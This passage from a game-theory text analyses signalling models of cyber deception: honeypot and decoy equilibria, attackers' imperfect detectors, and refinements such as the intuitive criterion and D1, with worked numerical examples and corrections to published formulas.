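MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* solves the same game with 20% strong types. In equilibrium, weak types bluff a quarter of the time and the opponent fights half of those who look strong. The text also shows why only weak types can mix. Whatever the opponent does, a strong type's gain from sending the strong-looking message is 2 higher than a weak type's. If weak types are willing to send it, strong types strictly prefer to, so both types can't be indifferent at once. If only strong types mixed, the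 message would prove their strength and the opponent would not fight anyone who sent it, so strong types would always send it.

### When only the decoys choose

In the honeypot model of Xu and colleagues, normal machines look busy with fixed probability $\gamma$ and only honeypots choose their display, so the paper doesn't sort its equilibria into pooling and separating. No display can reveal that a machine is a honeypot, because some normal machines always show each display.

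Besides the payoffs described earlier, a honeypot pays $c_d$ extra to look busy and $\beta$ for upkeep. The equilibrium depends on how many honeypots it takes to make attacks break even. The number of busy honeypots needed for each busy normal machine is $A$, and the number of quiet honeypots needed for each quiet normal machine is $B$:

$$A = \frac{hg\alpha - c_a}{f\alpha + c_a}, \qquad B = \frac{g\alpha - c_a}{\alpha + c_a}.$$

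The numerators are what the attacker gains from a normal machine, and the denominators are what it loses on a honeypot. The boundaries between the three ranges of honeypot share are

$$p_1 = \frac{A\gamma}{1 + A\gamma}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{A\gamma + B(1-\gamma)}{1 + A\gamma + B(1-\gamma)}.$$

For example, let $\alpha$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ all be 2, let $c_a$ and $c_d$ be 1, and let $\gamma$ be 0.5. Then $A = 7/5$ and $B = 1$. Of 100 normal machines, 50 are busy and 50 are quiet, so 70 busy honeypots offset the busy machines and 50 quiet honeypots offset the quiet ones. The boundaries are therefore at 70 and 120 honeypots, which correspond to honeypot shares of $70/170 \approx 0.41$ and $120/220 \approx 0.55$.

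| Honeypots per 100 normal machines | Busy honeypots | Attack rate, busy | Attack rate, quiet | Average payoff from a normal machine | Payoff from a honeypot, before upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 70 | all | 100% | 100% | −6 | 3 |
| 70 to 120 | 70 | 75% | 100% | −5 | 2 |
| More than 120 | 70 | 25% | 0% | −1 | 0 |

With fewer than 70 honeypots, attacking is worthwhile even if all of them look busy. With more than 70, exactly 70 look busy and the rest look quiet. If more looked busy, the attacker would leave busy machines alone, and the honeypots would look quiet to save the cost of looking busy.

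In the middle range, there are too few quiet honeypots to protect the quiet normal machines, so the attacker attacks every quiet machine. A quiet honeypot earns $\alpha = 2$, and a busy one earns $4r - 1$ if the attacker attacks busy machines with probability $r$. Honeypots mix only if these payoffs are equal, so $r = 3/4$, or $(\alpha + c_d)/(f\alpha)$ in general. With more than 120 honeypots, over 50 look quiet, so the attacker leaves quiet machines alone. A quiet honeypot then earns nothing, so $4r - 1 = 0$ and $r = 1/4$, or $c_d/(f\alpha)$ in general.

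Xu and colleagues prove that the game has a unique equilibrium for every share of honeypots other than $p_1$ and $p_2$, and that players who learn from past play reach it if the share is close to the one that is best for the defender. In all three ranges of this example, though, normal machines would look quiet if they could choose how to look.

In their numerical example, Xu and colleagues recommend a honeypot share just above $p_2$ when $\gamma$ is below 0.79 and one just below $p_1$ when it is higher. But under their formulas, the share just above $p_2$ is better for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.85$, for example, the payoff per normal machine is about −28.7 just above $p_2$ and about −33.5 just below $p_1$.

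Mixing can also result from a detector that gives evidence of lying. In a model from *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019), such a detector removes the pooling equilibria for a middle range of priors, and both sides have to mix.

### Each side's rates depend on the other side's payoffs

In the decoy game at 50% decoys, the attack rate of 20% depends only on the defender's payoffs, and the posing rate of 15/22 depends only on the attacker's. If a real machine becomes worth 20 to the attacker instead of 15, the attacker still attacks 20% of machines that look real, but decoys pose as real with probability 20/22. If observing an attack on a decoy becomes worth 10 to the defender instead of 5, decoys pose as often as before, but the attack rate halves to 10%.

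*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls this property of mixed equilibria "curious and well-known". Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, based an argument about crime on it. Drivers prefer to speed only when the police do not patrol, and the police prefer to patrol only when drivers speed, so both must mix.

Suppose speeding gains a driver 1 if there is no patrol and loses 4 if there is one. Drivers are indifferent when the police patrol a fifth of the time. If a higher fine raises the loss to 9, the police patrol only a tenth of the time. The rate of speeding doesn't change, because it has to keep the police indifferent and their payoffs haven't changed. Tsebelis accepts that a higher fine may reduce speeding at first. The police then patrol less, and speeding returns to its old rate.

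Critics replied that the result is less general. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found that it holds in some cases but not in others. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) reports Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's objection that it fails if the police can announce a patrol rate first and stick to it, or if both sides choose from a continuous range of effort instead of a few options. Franckx studied firms that choose how much to spend on complying with a rule while an agency decides whether to inspect them. In this model, small changes in fines alter the inspection rate but not how often firms choose each level of spending. Large changes can alter which levels firms choose between, or produce an equilibrium without mixing.

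The guard game has the same pattern. If $k$ rises from 1 to 1.5, weak defenders still show a guard with probability 3/7, but the attacker attacks only a quarter of the guards it sees instead of half. Raising $k$ therefore makes a shown guard safer without making bluffs rarer. Once $k$ passes 2, weak defenders stop bluffing and the equilibrium separates.

The defender's stake in a real machine has a similar threshold in the decoy game. An attack on a real machine lowers the defender's payoff by 11, and raising this loss to 20 changes neither rate. Above 27.5, avoiding a 20% risk of attack is worth more than the disguise cost of 5.5, so the game moves to the middle row of the table, where every machine looks like a decoy and the attacker attacks none of them.

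The pattern is clear only when a change affects just one player's payoffs. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the defender's gain from an attack on a honeypot is also the attacker's loss, apart from the other costs. In the worked example, doubling $f$ from 2 to 4 makes an attack on a busy honeypot twice as valuable to the defender and more damaging to the attacker. With 150 honeypots per 100 normal machines, the attack rate on busy machines falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the number of busy honeypots falls from 70 to about 39.

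## When the attacker can test the message

In the decoy game, the attacker must choose after seeing only how a machine looks, but intruders often check further. *Deception by Design* describes Honeypot Hunter, a tool that opens a false mail server on the intruder's computer and tests whether a suspect server will connect back to it. Another technique times a loop of processor instructions that runs more slowly on a virtual machine, a software-simulated computer often used to host honeypots. These tests are sometimes wrong, so the attacker updates their belief but remains uncertain.

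Pawlick and colleagues represent this by adding one step to the signalling game. After the defender chooses a display, a detector either raises an alarm or stays silent, and the attacker sees both the display and the result before replying. The alarm sounds with probability $\beta$ if the display is false (the hit rate) and with probability $\alpha$ if it is true (the false alarm rate). Both players know these rates and neither can change them. Disguise itself does not lower the defender's payoff, which Pawlick and colleagues think reasonable when a defender writes a disguise program once and uses it many times.

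The detector can be a tool, or it can represent the clues that give a disguise away. For example, a decoy that simulates activity may receive all its traffic from one source, or show mouse movements that no person would make.

### Updating the belief twice

The attacker first updates on the display, using Bayes' rule as before, and then treats the result as a new prior and updates again on the detector's result $e$. If $\lambda(e \mid t,m)$ is the probability of that result for type $t$ with display $m$, then

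$$\mu(t \mid m,e) = \frac{\lambda(e \mid t,m)\,\mu(t \mid m)}{\sum_{t'} \lambda(e \mid t',m)\,\mu(t' \mid m)}.$$

Suppose the test has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30%, and the network has 70 real machines and 30 decoys. All the real machines look real, and so do 20 of the decoys. A machine that looks real is therefore a decoy with probability 20/90, or about 0.22. The alarm sounds for 18 of those 20 decoys and for 21 of the 70 real machines, so the probability after an alarm is 18/39, or about 0.46. Without an alarm, it is 2/51, or about 0.04. The attacker's break-even belief is still 15/37, or about 0.41, so the attacker leaves after an alarm and attacks otherwise.

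An alarm is evidence that the display is false. It suggests that a machine that looks real is a decoy, and that one that looks like a decoy is real.

### Why alarms don't protect honest labels

In the same network, only decoys look like decoys, so the attacker is certain that those 10 machines are decoys. No alarm can change a belief of 1, so if the alarm sounds for one of them, the attacker concludes that it is a false alarm.

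This is why a detector does not help sustain the separating equilibrium. Under honest labels, the attacker is certain of each machine's type and attributes every alarm to error. If the defender disguised a real machine as a decoy, the alarm would go off nine times in ten, but the attacker would still leave the machine alone. The disguise costs needed for honest labels therefore remain 11 for a real machine and 5 for a decoy, whatever the hit rate.

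The answer changes if false alarms never happen. An alarm is then an off-path event under honest labels, and the attacker may believe that it exposes a lie. With a hit rate of 90%, disguising a real machine averts an attack only one time in ten. That is worth 1.1 to the defender, and posing a decoy as real is worth 0.5. The disguise costs in the decoy game are higher, at 5.5 and 1 respectively, so honest labels become an equilibrium. They still fail when disguise is free, because the defender gains whenever a lie escapes detection.

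With a false alarm rate of one in a million, this would no longer be an equilibrium, but behaviour would hardly change. The defender would lie about a tiny fraction of machines, just enough to make it worthwhile for the attacker to act on an alarm.

### Which pools survive

When disguise is free and there is no detector, the decoy game has a pooling equilibrium on each display, whatever the share of decoys. To see how a detector affects these equilibria, suppose that all machines share a display. The attacker breaks even when the machines under suspicion include 15 decoys for every 22 real ones.

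If every machine looks real, the alarm sounds for 90% of the decoys and 30% of the real machines. Among the machines with alarms, the attacker breaks even when $0.9D = 0.3 \times 15$, so $D = 5$. That is 5 decoys in 27 machines, or 19%. The other three cases are calculated the same way.

| Shared display | Detector | Decoys per 22 real machines at break-even | Share of decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a decoy | silent | 2.1 | 0.09 |
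| Looks real | alarm | 5 | 0.19 |
| Looks like a decoy | alarm | 45 | 0.67 |
| Looks real | silent | 105 | 0.83 |

The attacker attacks if there are fewer decoys than this and leaves if there are more. *Game Theory for Cyber Deception* (Pawlick, 2018) gives the general formula for each boundary. If $L$ is the probability of the detector's result for a real machine divided by its probability for a decoy, the boundary is $15L/(15L+22)$. For an alarm on a machine that looks real, $L$ is 1/3.

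A pool survives only where the attacker gives the same reply with or without an alarm.

| Share of decoys | All machines look real | All machines look like decoys | Attacker's reply in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | equilibrium | equilibrium | attacks everything |
| 9% to 19% | equilibrium | no | attacks everything |
| 19% to 67% | no | no | – |
| 67% to 83% | no | equilibrium | leaves everything |
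| Above 83% | equilibrium | equilibrium | leaves everything |

The detector also makes the surviving pools harder to support. Without it, both pools held if the attacker kept the prior after seeing an unused display. With it, when 15% of machines are decoys, real machines stay in the pool on "looks real" only if the attacker attacks any machine that looks like a decoy, even when the detector is silent. An attacker who starts from the prior would raise the probability of a decoy from 0.15 to 0.55 after silence and leave. That probability must be below 0.09 before the detector's result, so the attacker has to read the decoy label as a sign of a real machine.

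### Why no pool survives in the middle

Suppose 28% of machines are decoys and every machine looks real. The attacker attacks after silence and leaves after an alarm. The detector is silent for 70% of real machines and 10% of decoys, so the attacker attacks them at those rates. The defender will make a real machine look like a decoy if that lowers its chance of being attacked, and will do the same with a decoy if that raises its chance.

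| Attacker's reply to a machine that looks like a decoy | Attack rate on a real machine that switches (now 70%) | Attack rate on a decoy that switches (now 10%) | Which type gains by switching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always attack | 100% | 100% | decoys |
| Always leave | 0% | 0% | real machines |
| Attack only after an alarm | 90% | 30% | decoys |
| Attack only after silence | 10% | 70% | both |

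Pawlick and colleagues rule out the pool by checking these four replies. Randomised replies fail too. To keep decoys in the pool, the attacker can attack at most a third of the machines that look like decoys and set off the alarm, because 30% of honest decoys set it off and the total attack rate on honest decoys must not exceed 10%. A real machine in disguise would then face an attack rate of at most about a third, well below 70%.

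The reply in the third row of the table comes closest to working. In general, it deters real machines if $\beta \ge 1-\alpha$ and decoys if $\beta \le 1-\alpha$. Both conditions hold only if $\alpha + \beta = 1$.

Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if the rates add up to more than 1 and conservative if they add up to less. Pooling on "looks real" fails with an aggressive detector because a decoy labelled as a decoy sets off so many false alarms that it attracts more attacks than one labelled as real. It fails with a conservative detector because the detector misses many of the real machines labelled as decoys.

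*Deception by Design* had already found this gap by computer in 2015, using the same stakes. With 60% real machines, the game had no pure-strategy equilibrium for any of three imperfect detectors. With 90% or 20% real machines, it had one for each detector. The later boundary formulas agree with all of these results.

| Hit rate and false alarm rate | Range of decoy shares with no pool |
|---|---|
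| 80% and 50% | 30% to 52% |
| 80% and 0% | 12% to 77% |
| 100% and 50% | 25% to 58% |

A 60% share of real machines means 40% decoys, which lies inside all three ranges, while 10% and 80% lie outside them.

These results depend on what the detector measures. The model assumes that the alarm reacts equally well to both kinds of lie, but the timing test does not, because a virtual machine runs the loop slowly whatever its label. The label therefore has no effect on what the attacker learns from the test. If the attacker ignores the label and acts only on the test result, the defender has no reason to switch labels, so a pooling equilibrium exists at every share of decoys. Only clues that come from the disguise itself, such as simulated mouse movements, can remove the pooling equilibria.

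### The mixed equilibrium at 28% decoys

In the middle range both types of machine mix between displays, which was impossible in the decoy game with disguise costs. With a detector, the attacker responds to four situations instead of two, so it can make the defender indifferent between displays for both types at once.

With the aggressive detector, the attacker believes the display whenever the detector is silent, attacking machines that look real and leaving those that look like decoys. After an alarm, it mixes. Let $A$ be the probability that it attacks a machine that looks real after an alarm, and $B$ the same probability for a machine that looks like a decoy. The defender must be indifferent between the displays for each type, so each type must face the same attack rate with either one:

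$$\text{real: } 0.7 + 0.3A = 0.9B, \qquad \text{decoy: } 0.1 + 0.9A = 0.3B.$$

The solution is $A = 1/6$ and $B = 5/6$. After an alarm, the attacker therefore acts against the display five times out of six, leaving alone machines that look real and attacking machines that look like decoys. Overall, it attacks 75% of real machines and 25% of decoys, whichever display they carry.

The defender's rates have to make the attacker indifferent after an alarm. Let $q$ be the probability that a real machine poses as a decoy and $r$ the probability that a decoy honestly looks like one. Balancing the attacker's gains and losses for each display gives

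$$0.72(1-q) \times 0.3 \times 15 = 0.28(1-r) \times 0.9 \times 22,$$
$$0.72\,q \times 0.9 \times 15 = 0.28\,r \times 0.3 \times 22.$$

The first equation is for machines that look real, and the second is for machines that look like decoys. The solution is $q = 4/45$, or about 0.09, and $r = 36/77$, or about 0.47, as Pawlick and colleagues report. About 79% of machines have a true label.

The formulas printed in their theorems do not give these rates. At 28% decoys, Theorem 3 of the 2018 paper gives 0.06 for $q$ and 0.77 for $r$. With those rates, a machine that looks real and sets off the alarm would be a decoy with probability only 0.23, so the attacker would always attack it and the equilibrium would collapse. Theorems 2 and 3 have exchanged symbols. Theorem 3, for aggressive detectors, has $1-\alpha$ where it needs $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ where it needs $\alpha$. Theorem 2, for conservative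 ones, has $\beta$ where it needs $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ where it needs $1-\beta$. The same formulas appear in Pawlick's slides and in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*. The equations in the 2018 appendix are correct. With $k = 22d/(15(1-d))$, where $d$ is the share of decoys, they give for an aggressive detector

$$q = \frac{\alpha(\beta k - \alpha)}{\beta^2 - \alpha^2}, \qquad r = \frac{\beta(\beta k - \alpha)}{k(\beta^2 - \alpha^2)}.$$

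Both rates are 0 at the lower end of the middle range and 1 at the upper end, so the mixed equilibrium matches the adjacent pooling equilibrium at each end.

With this strategy, the attacker also loses nothing if the defender makes mistakes. Each type faces the same attack rate with either display, so the attacker's payoff is the same however the defender labels its machines.

### Honest displays and useful detectors

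Pawlick and colleagues prove that, when the attacker's two stakes are equal and the equilibrium is unique, displays are true at least half the time with an aggressive detector and at most half the time with a conservative one. The claim in *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) that evidence "forces majority-truthful behavior" is true only of aggressive detectors.

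More honest displays do not help the attacker, because an attacker who knows that most displays are false can take each one to mean the opposite. A conservative detector with a 70% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate produces the same game as the detector with rates of 90% and 30%, except that the two displays are swapped and silence takes the place of the alarm. With the conservative detector and 28% decoys, only 21% of displays are true, but the attacker attacks the same share of each type and gets the same payoff as with the other detector.

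The attacker's benefit depends on how much its attack rates differ between real machines and decoys. In the middle range, an aggressive detector leads the attacker to attack a share $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ of real machines and $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of decoys. Pawlick and colleagues report from numerical experiments that, for a fixed gap between the detector's two rates, $\beta$ and $\alpha$, the attacker does best when they add up to 1. For example, with a gap of 60 percentage points, the attacker attacks 75% of real machines when the detector's rates are 90% and 30%. The share is also 75% when they are 70% and 10%, although that detector is conservative and follows a different formula. When the rates are 80% and 20%, the attacker attacks 80% of real machines and fewer decoys, 20%.

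### How a better detector can help the defender

An accurate detector sometimes helps the side that uses disguise, even though it makes the disguise easier to detect. Pawlick and colleagues give the example of a network with 10% decoys. An attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything. With a good detector, the attacker acts on its results and attacks less often, and the defender's payoff rises. Pawlick and Zhu (2021), in *Honey-X*, give the same explanation and call the strategy of attacking everything "reckless".

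Suppose there are 90 real machines and 10 decoys, and the detector flags 90% of the decoys and, by mistake, 10% of the real machines. An attacker who follows it leaves 9 decoys and 9 real machines alone. The defender gains 11 for each real machine that escapes and loses 5 for each decoy the attacker avoids, a net gain of $99 - 45 = 54$. The attacker gives up $9 \times 15 = 135$ on the real machines and saves $9 \times 22 = 198$ on the decoys, a net gain of 63. Both sides can gain because the defender gains more from a false alarm than it loses from a correct one.

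The table gives each side's average payoff per machine, with the defender's first.

| Share of decoys | No detector | 90% hits, 30% false alarms | 90% hits, 10% false alarms | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.5, 11.3 | −8.5, 11.3 | −7.96, 11.93 | −9, 13.5 |
| 28% | −5.8, 4.64 | −4.87, 6.56 | −6.27, 9.10 | −7.2, 10.8 |
| 50% | 0.5, 0 | −3, 2.88 | −4.2, 5.65 | −5, 7.5 |
| 75% | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0 | −1.85, 1.73 | −2.5, 3.75 |

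The attacker never loses from a better detector. The defender gains only when the detector stops an attacker who would otherwise have attacked everything. The defender does best when the detector is just good enough for the attacker to act on, because any further improvement exposes more real machines and leaves fewer decoys hidden.

When more than 41% of machines are decoys, the attacker's detector can't help the defender, because without it the attacker would leave every machine alone. In *Deception by Design*, a detector with an 80% hit rate and a 50% false alarm rate helps the defender when roughly 60% to 70% of machines are real, but lowers the defender's payoff from 0.5 to about −2 when 50% are real.

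A detector also raises the number of decoys needed to deter every attack. Without one, slightly more than 15 decoys are enough for 22 real machines. Against a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 30% false alarm rate, the defender needs more than 45 decoys, or more than 135 if the false alarm rate falls to 10%. Payoffs that leave out the cost of running decoys understate how much the detector harms the defender.

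### Investigating only when the message says little

*Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* also covers messages on a continuous scale, such as a reported position. The sender wants the receiver's estimate to exceed the truth by $b$, and a misreport lowers the sender's payoff by $k$ times the square of the error. Over the lower part of the scale, every type except the lowest exaggerates, and the receiver corrects for it, so the message still reveals the truth. The exaggeration grows from zero towards $b/k$. With $b = 1$ and $k = 2$, it approaches half a unit.

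Near the top of the scale, senders have no room left to exaggerate, so some types pool on the same report. The receiver investigates only in that region. It splits the range of types that share a report into two parts and gathers noisy evidence about which part contains the true type. Only the receiver knows how accurate its investigation is, whereas in the honeypot model the defender knows exactly how accurate the attacker's detector is.

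## Which off-path beliefs are reasonable

Because perfect Bayesian equilibrium leaves beliefs after unused messages free, some pooling equilibria rest on beliefs that nobody should hold.

In the guard game with 90% strong defenders and $k = 1$, the pooling equilibrium where every defender hides holds only if the attacker takes a visible guard as a sign of weakness. This belief is unreasonable because a weak defender gets 3 in this equilibrium and could get at most 2 by showing a guard, so weak defenders are the least likely to show one. A refinement is an extra rule that excludes equilibria that depend on such beliefs.

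### Sequential equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium bases off-path beliefs on small mistakes. *Equilibrium Refinements* (Manea, 2016) explains that it starts from strategies in which every player makes every possible move with positive probability, so Bayes' rule always applies. The equilibrium beliefs must be the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives as the probabilities of the mistakes shrink to zero.

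Requiring off-path beliefs to come from small mistakes rules out nothing in a signalling game, because the mistakes can have any pattern. In the decoy game with 30% decoys, the equilibrium where every machine looks real requires the attacker to believe that a machine that looks like a decoy is one with probability exactly 15/37. Suppose that, by mistake, 22 in every million real machines and 35 in every million decoys look like decoys. The ratio of real machines to decoys among them is then $0.7 \times 22$ to $0.3 \times 35$, or 22 to 15, which gives the required belief. The belief stays the same if both error rates shrink towards zero in proportion. Other ratios of error rates give other beliefs, and if one rate shrinks so much faster that its ratio to the other goes to zero, the belief approaches certainty.

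Sequential equilibrium restricts off-path beliefs more in longer games. For example, if two attackers saw the same unused display one after the other, they would have to hold the same belief about it.

### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, proposed several restrictions on off-path beliefs, of which the intuitive criterion is the best known. Under this criterion, the receiver rules out any type that could not gain by sending the unused message, whatever the reply. The test applies to each unused message separately.

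1. List the replies that are best for the receiver under at least one belief.
2. For each type, find the highest payoff that any of these replies would give it. Strike out the type if this is less than its equilibrium payoff.
3. List the replies that are best for the receiver under beliefs that give the struck-out types probability zero.
4. Look for a remaining type that would get more than its equilibrium payoff from every reply on this shorter list. If there is one, the equilibrium fails.

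In symbols, let $u^*(t)$ be type $t$'s equilibrium payoff, and let $BR(S,m)$ be the replies to $m$ that are best under some belief confined to the set of types $S$. The types that survive step 2 are

$$T(m) = \Big\{t : \max_{a \in BR(T,m)} u(t,m,a) \ge u^*(t)\Big\},$$

and the equilibrium fails if some type $t$ in $T(m)$ has

$$\min_{a \in BR(T(m),m)} u(t,m,a) > u^*(t).$$

If step 2 strikes out every type, nobody has a reason to send the message and the equilibrium passes.

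Step 1 matters because it leaves out replies that the receiver would never choose. Manea imagines a receiver who could also pay the sender a million dollars. Every type would gain from that reply, so if it counted, no type would ever be struck out.

For the guard game with $k = 1$ and 90% strong defenders, step 2 gives the following results.

| Equilibrium | Type | Equilibrium payoff | Best possible payoff from the unused message | Struck out? |
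|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hide | Strong | 2 | 3 | no |
| Both hide | Weak | 3 | 2 | yes |
| Both show | Strong | 3 | 2 | yes |
| Both show | Weak | 2 | 3 | no |

In the equilibrium where both types hide, the attacker must conclude that a visible guard belongs to a strong defender, so the attacker's best reply is to leave. A strong defender who shows a guard then gets 3 instead of 2, so this equilibrium fails.

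If both types show the guard, the criterion requires the attacker to believe that a defender who hides it is weak. This is the same belief that supported the equilibrium. The attacker's best reply is to attack, so a weak defender who hides gets 1 instead of 2, and the equilibrium passes.

When $k$ is 2 or more, the guard game has a separating equilibrium, in which only strong defenders show their guard, as well as the pool on hiding. The pool gives a weak defender $k + 2$, and showing a guard can still give it no more than 2, so the test strikes out the weak type and the pool fails as before. The separating equilibrium uses both messages, which leaves nothing to test. With $k = 3$, the criterion therefore selects the equilibrium in which both types get 3 over the one in which strong defenders get 2 and weak ones get 5. (At exactly $k = 2$, the pool on showing also exists and passes.)

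With more messages than types, the criterion can also remove separating equilibria. In Spence's job market, where applicants are worth 1 or 2, any amount of schooling from 1 to 2 units can separate them. Suppose productive applicants choose 1.5 units, for a payoff of 1.25. An unproductive applicant with 1.2 units could get at most $2 - 1.2 = 0.8$, less than the 1 available without schooling, so employers must treat 1.2 units as proof of high productivity. Productive applicants would then get 1.4 by choosing only 1.2 units. The same argument excludes every amount above 1, and with two types it also excludes every pool.

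Theorists still use the criterion. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) extends it to games with infinitely many types. In these games, Bayes' rule can also fail to determine the receiver's belief after a message that only a negligible set of types sends.

### D1 and divinity

The intuitive criterion rules out only types that cannot possibly gain by deviating. *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987) introduced divine equilibrium, which also compares how readily the types would deviate. D1 is a stricter version of the same idea and is easier to apply.

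1. For each type, find the replies to the unused message, including mixtures, that would make it better off than in equilibrium, and those at which it would break even.
2. Strike out a type if some other type would gain from every reply at which the first would gain or break even.
3. Look for a reply that deters all types and is best for the receiver under a belief confined to the remaining types. If there is none, the equilibrium fails.

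Suppose that customers like visible security, so that even a weak defender prefers showing a guard, by 0.5 (the guard game with $k = -0.5$). Both types hiding is still an equilibrium, with payoffs of 2 for strong defenders and 1.5 for weak ones, provided that the attacker attacks a visible guard with probability $q$ of at least 0.5. Either type could gain by showing a guard if the attacker then left, so the intuitive criterion rules out neither type, and the equilibrium passes.

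The pooling equilibrium in which neither type shows a guard fails D1. Let $q$ be the probability that the attacker attacks after seeing a guard. A weak defender would gain from showing a guard if $q$ were below 0.25, and a strong one would gain if $q$ were below 0.5. Every attack rate that would tempt a weak defender, or leave it indifferent, would therefore tempt a strong one. D1 then requires the attacker to believe that any defender showing a guard is strong. Given that belief the attacker leaves, so strong defenders switch to showing a guard.

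Divinity requires only that the receiver give the type less easily tempted to deviate no more weight than it has under the prior. Here the attacker can put at most a 10% probability on a defender with a visible guard being weak. That is low enough for the attacker to leave, so the result is the same as under D1. If a 5% chance of weakness were enough to make attacking worthwhile, a belief of 8% would satisfy divinity and support the equilibrium, but D1 would still rule the equilibrium out.

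The tests differ more when there are more than two types. Zeng describes a job market with applicants worth 1, 2 and 3, in shares of 35%, 20% and 45%. In one equilibrium, the lower two groups get no schooling and earn 1.36 each, while the top group gets 3.27 units of schooling. More than 1.64 units is never worthwhile for the lowest group. But a middle applicant who got that much schooling could be sure only of a wage of 2, for a payoff of about 1.18, which is less than 1.36, so the equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion.

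D1 rejects it because of a smaller deviation, to half a unit of schooling. At that level, the lowest group would gain only at a wage above 1.86, the middle group above 1.61 and the top group above 2.08. Employers must therefore believe that an applicant with half a unit is from the middle group and pay 2, which raises a middle applicant's payoff from 1.36 to 1.75.

A still stricter test, "never a weak best response", comes from Kohlberg and Mertens. It strikes out a type if, at every reply where that type breaks even, some other type would gain. The other type can differ from reply to reply. In Wolitzky's hiring example, the equilibrium in which no firm hires survives D1 but fails this test. A low-quality firm breaks even if the worker gives high effort a fifth of the time and the least effort otherwise, but a high-quality firm would then gain. The low-quality firm also breaks even if the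 worker splits evenly between medium and least effort, but a medium-quality firm would then gain. The test therefore strikes out the low-quality type, so the worker has no reason to choose the least effort, and every firm hires.

Every signalling game has at least one equilibrium that passes this strictest test. That equilibrium also passes D1 and the intuitive criterion, so none of the three tests can rule out every equilibrium of a game.

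### Why the decoy game's pool survives

With 30% decoys and disguise costs of 5.5 for a real machine and 1 for a decoy, every machine in the decoy game looks real. A real machine gets −10 and a decoy gets 4. A machine that looked like a decoy would get at most −4.5 if real and 5 if a decoy. Either type could therefore gain by looking like a decoy, so the intuitive criterion rules out neither type.

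D1 doesn't eliminate the pooling equilibrium either. A real machine gains from looking like a decoy only if the attacker would attack that display with probability below 0.5, and a decoy gains only if the probability is above 0.8. These ranges do not overlap, so neither contains the other and D1 excludes neither type. The attacker may therefore still hold the break-even belief of 15/37, which supports the pool.

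It even passes a test that implies both of these. *Signaling Games and Forward Induction* (Du, 2023) describes Govindan and Wilson's idea that the receiver explains an unexpected message by supposing the sender is unsure which of several equilibria with the same outcome is being played. Here those equilibria differ in the attack rate on the unused display, which can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. A defender who thinks the rate is 0.5 is willing to disguise a real machine, and one who thinks it is 0.8 is willing to let a decoy look like a decoy. The attacker can give these two explanations any weights, and so can reach any belief.

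The result does not depend on these numbers. It holds in any game with two types in which a receiver who recognises a type gives it the reply it likes least. If the intuitive criterion or D1 rules out one type after an off-path message, the receiver is certain of facing the other type and gives it its least favourite reply. That reply deters the other type, because the equilibrium already deterred it with a reply it liked at least as much. The ruled-out type does not gain from switching either, because any reply that would make it gain would also make the other type gain. The equilibrium therefore passes the criterion.

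For example, if disguising a real machine cost 12, the defender could never gain from doing it, and the attacker would have to conclude that any machine that looked like a decoy was one. The attacker would leave such machines alone, which is why the defender would not give decoys that appearance.

Refinements remove equilibria by letting a type prove its identity, which works only if some type wants to be recognised. Strong defenders do, but real machines and decoys do not. Cho and Sobel (1990) identify a class of games in which one such refinement leaves a single outcome. In these games, which include Spence's job market game, all types rank the replies in the same order. Zeng knows of no other class in which the established refinements greatly narrow the set of equilibria.

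An equilibrium that is bad for everyone can pass the intuitive criterion and D1 if the types want to hide which type they are. In an example that Zeng takes from Cho and Kreps, two equally likely types can end the game at once or let the receiver act. The sender and the receiver both do better if both types let the receiver act. But the equilibrium in which both types end the game passes both tests, because the receiver may believe that a deviation came from one type alone and give that type a reply it dislikes.

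The tests rarely remove equilibria in decoy games, but they can show that an odd-looking belief is sensible. For example, in the pool on "looks real" with free disguise, 15% decoys and a detector, the attacker has to treat a decoy label as a sign of a real machine. Decoys in that pool are already attacked as often as the defender could want, so relabelling one could not help the defender. Relabelling a real machine would help unless the attacker was certain to attack it, so the attacker has good reason to suspect that a machine labelled as a decoy is real.

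### Signals and mistakes

All of these tests except sequential equilibrium assume that an unexpected message is deliberate, but it might be an accident. Suppose every defender is meant to hide its guard, but a misconfigured server makes one guard visible. The attacker's belief should then depend on how often each type of defender makes such errors. With 90% strong defenders, the attacker would be right to attack if weak defenders exposed their guards by accident at least nine times as often as strong ones. That is possible if weak networks are also badly run.

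The case for applying a refinement is therefore stronger for a message that is very unlikely to be accidental, such as a passed security audit, than for one that could easily be a mistake, such as a wrong version number left by a careless update.

Even when a sender deviates deliberately, some types could have preferred a different deviation. *The epistemic spirit of divinity* (2022) takes this into account and arrives at a weaker condition than Banks and Sobel's. For example, if a strong defender who wanted to stand out would publish an audit, a defender who shows a guard but no audit may be weak after all.

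Cho and Kreps justified the intuitive criterion by imagining a speech in which the sender in effect tells the receiver, "I would have no reason to send this message if I were the other type, so you should believe that I am not." Wolitzky reports the objection that if players can make speeches, the model should include them. Clark and Fudenberg include them in *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, as messages that senders actually send. Every equilibrium that meets their condition also satisfies the intuitive criterion.

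Adding speech can change the game, though. In one of Zeng's examples, both types want to send the same message and have the receiver guess their type correctly. With speech they can do this and get 1 each. Without speech, a type that sends the message cannot show which type it is, and in every equilibrium at least one type gets only 0.1.

### What the usual message would then mean

Joseph Stiglitz objected that the intuitive criterion changes the receiver's belief after an unused message but keeps the old belief after the equilibrium message, although the two beliefs may be incompatible. Cho and Kreps discussed this objection in their 1987 paper.

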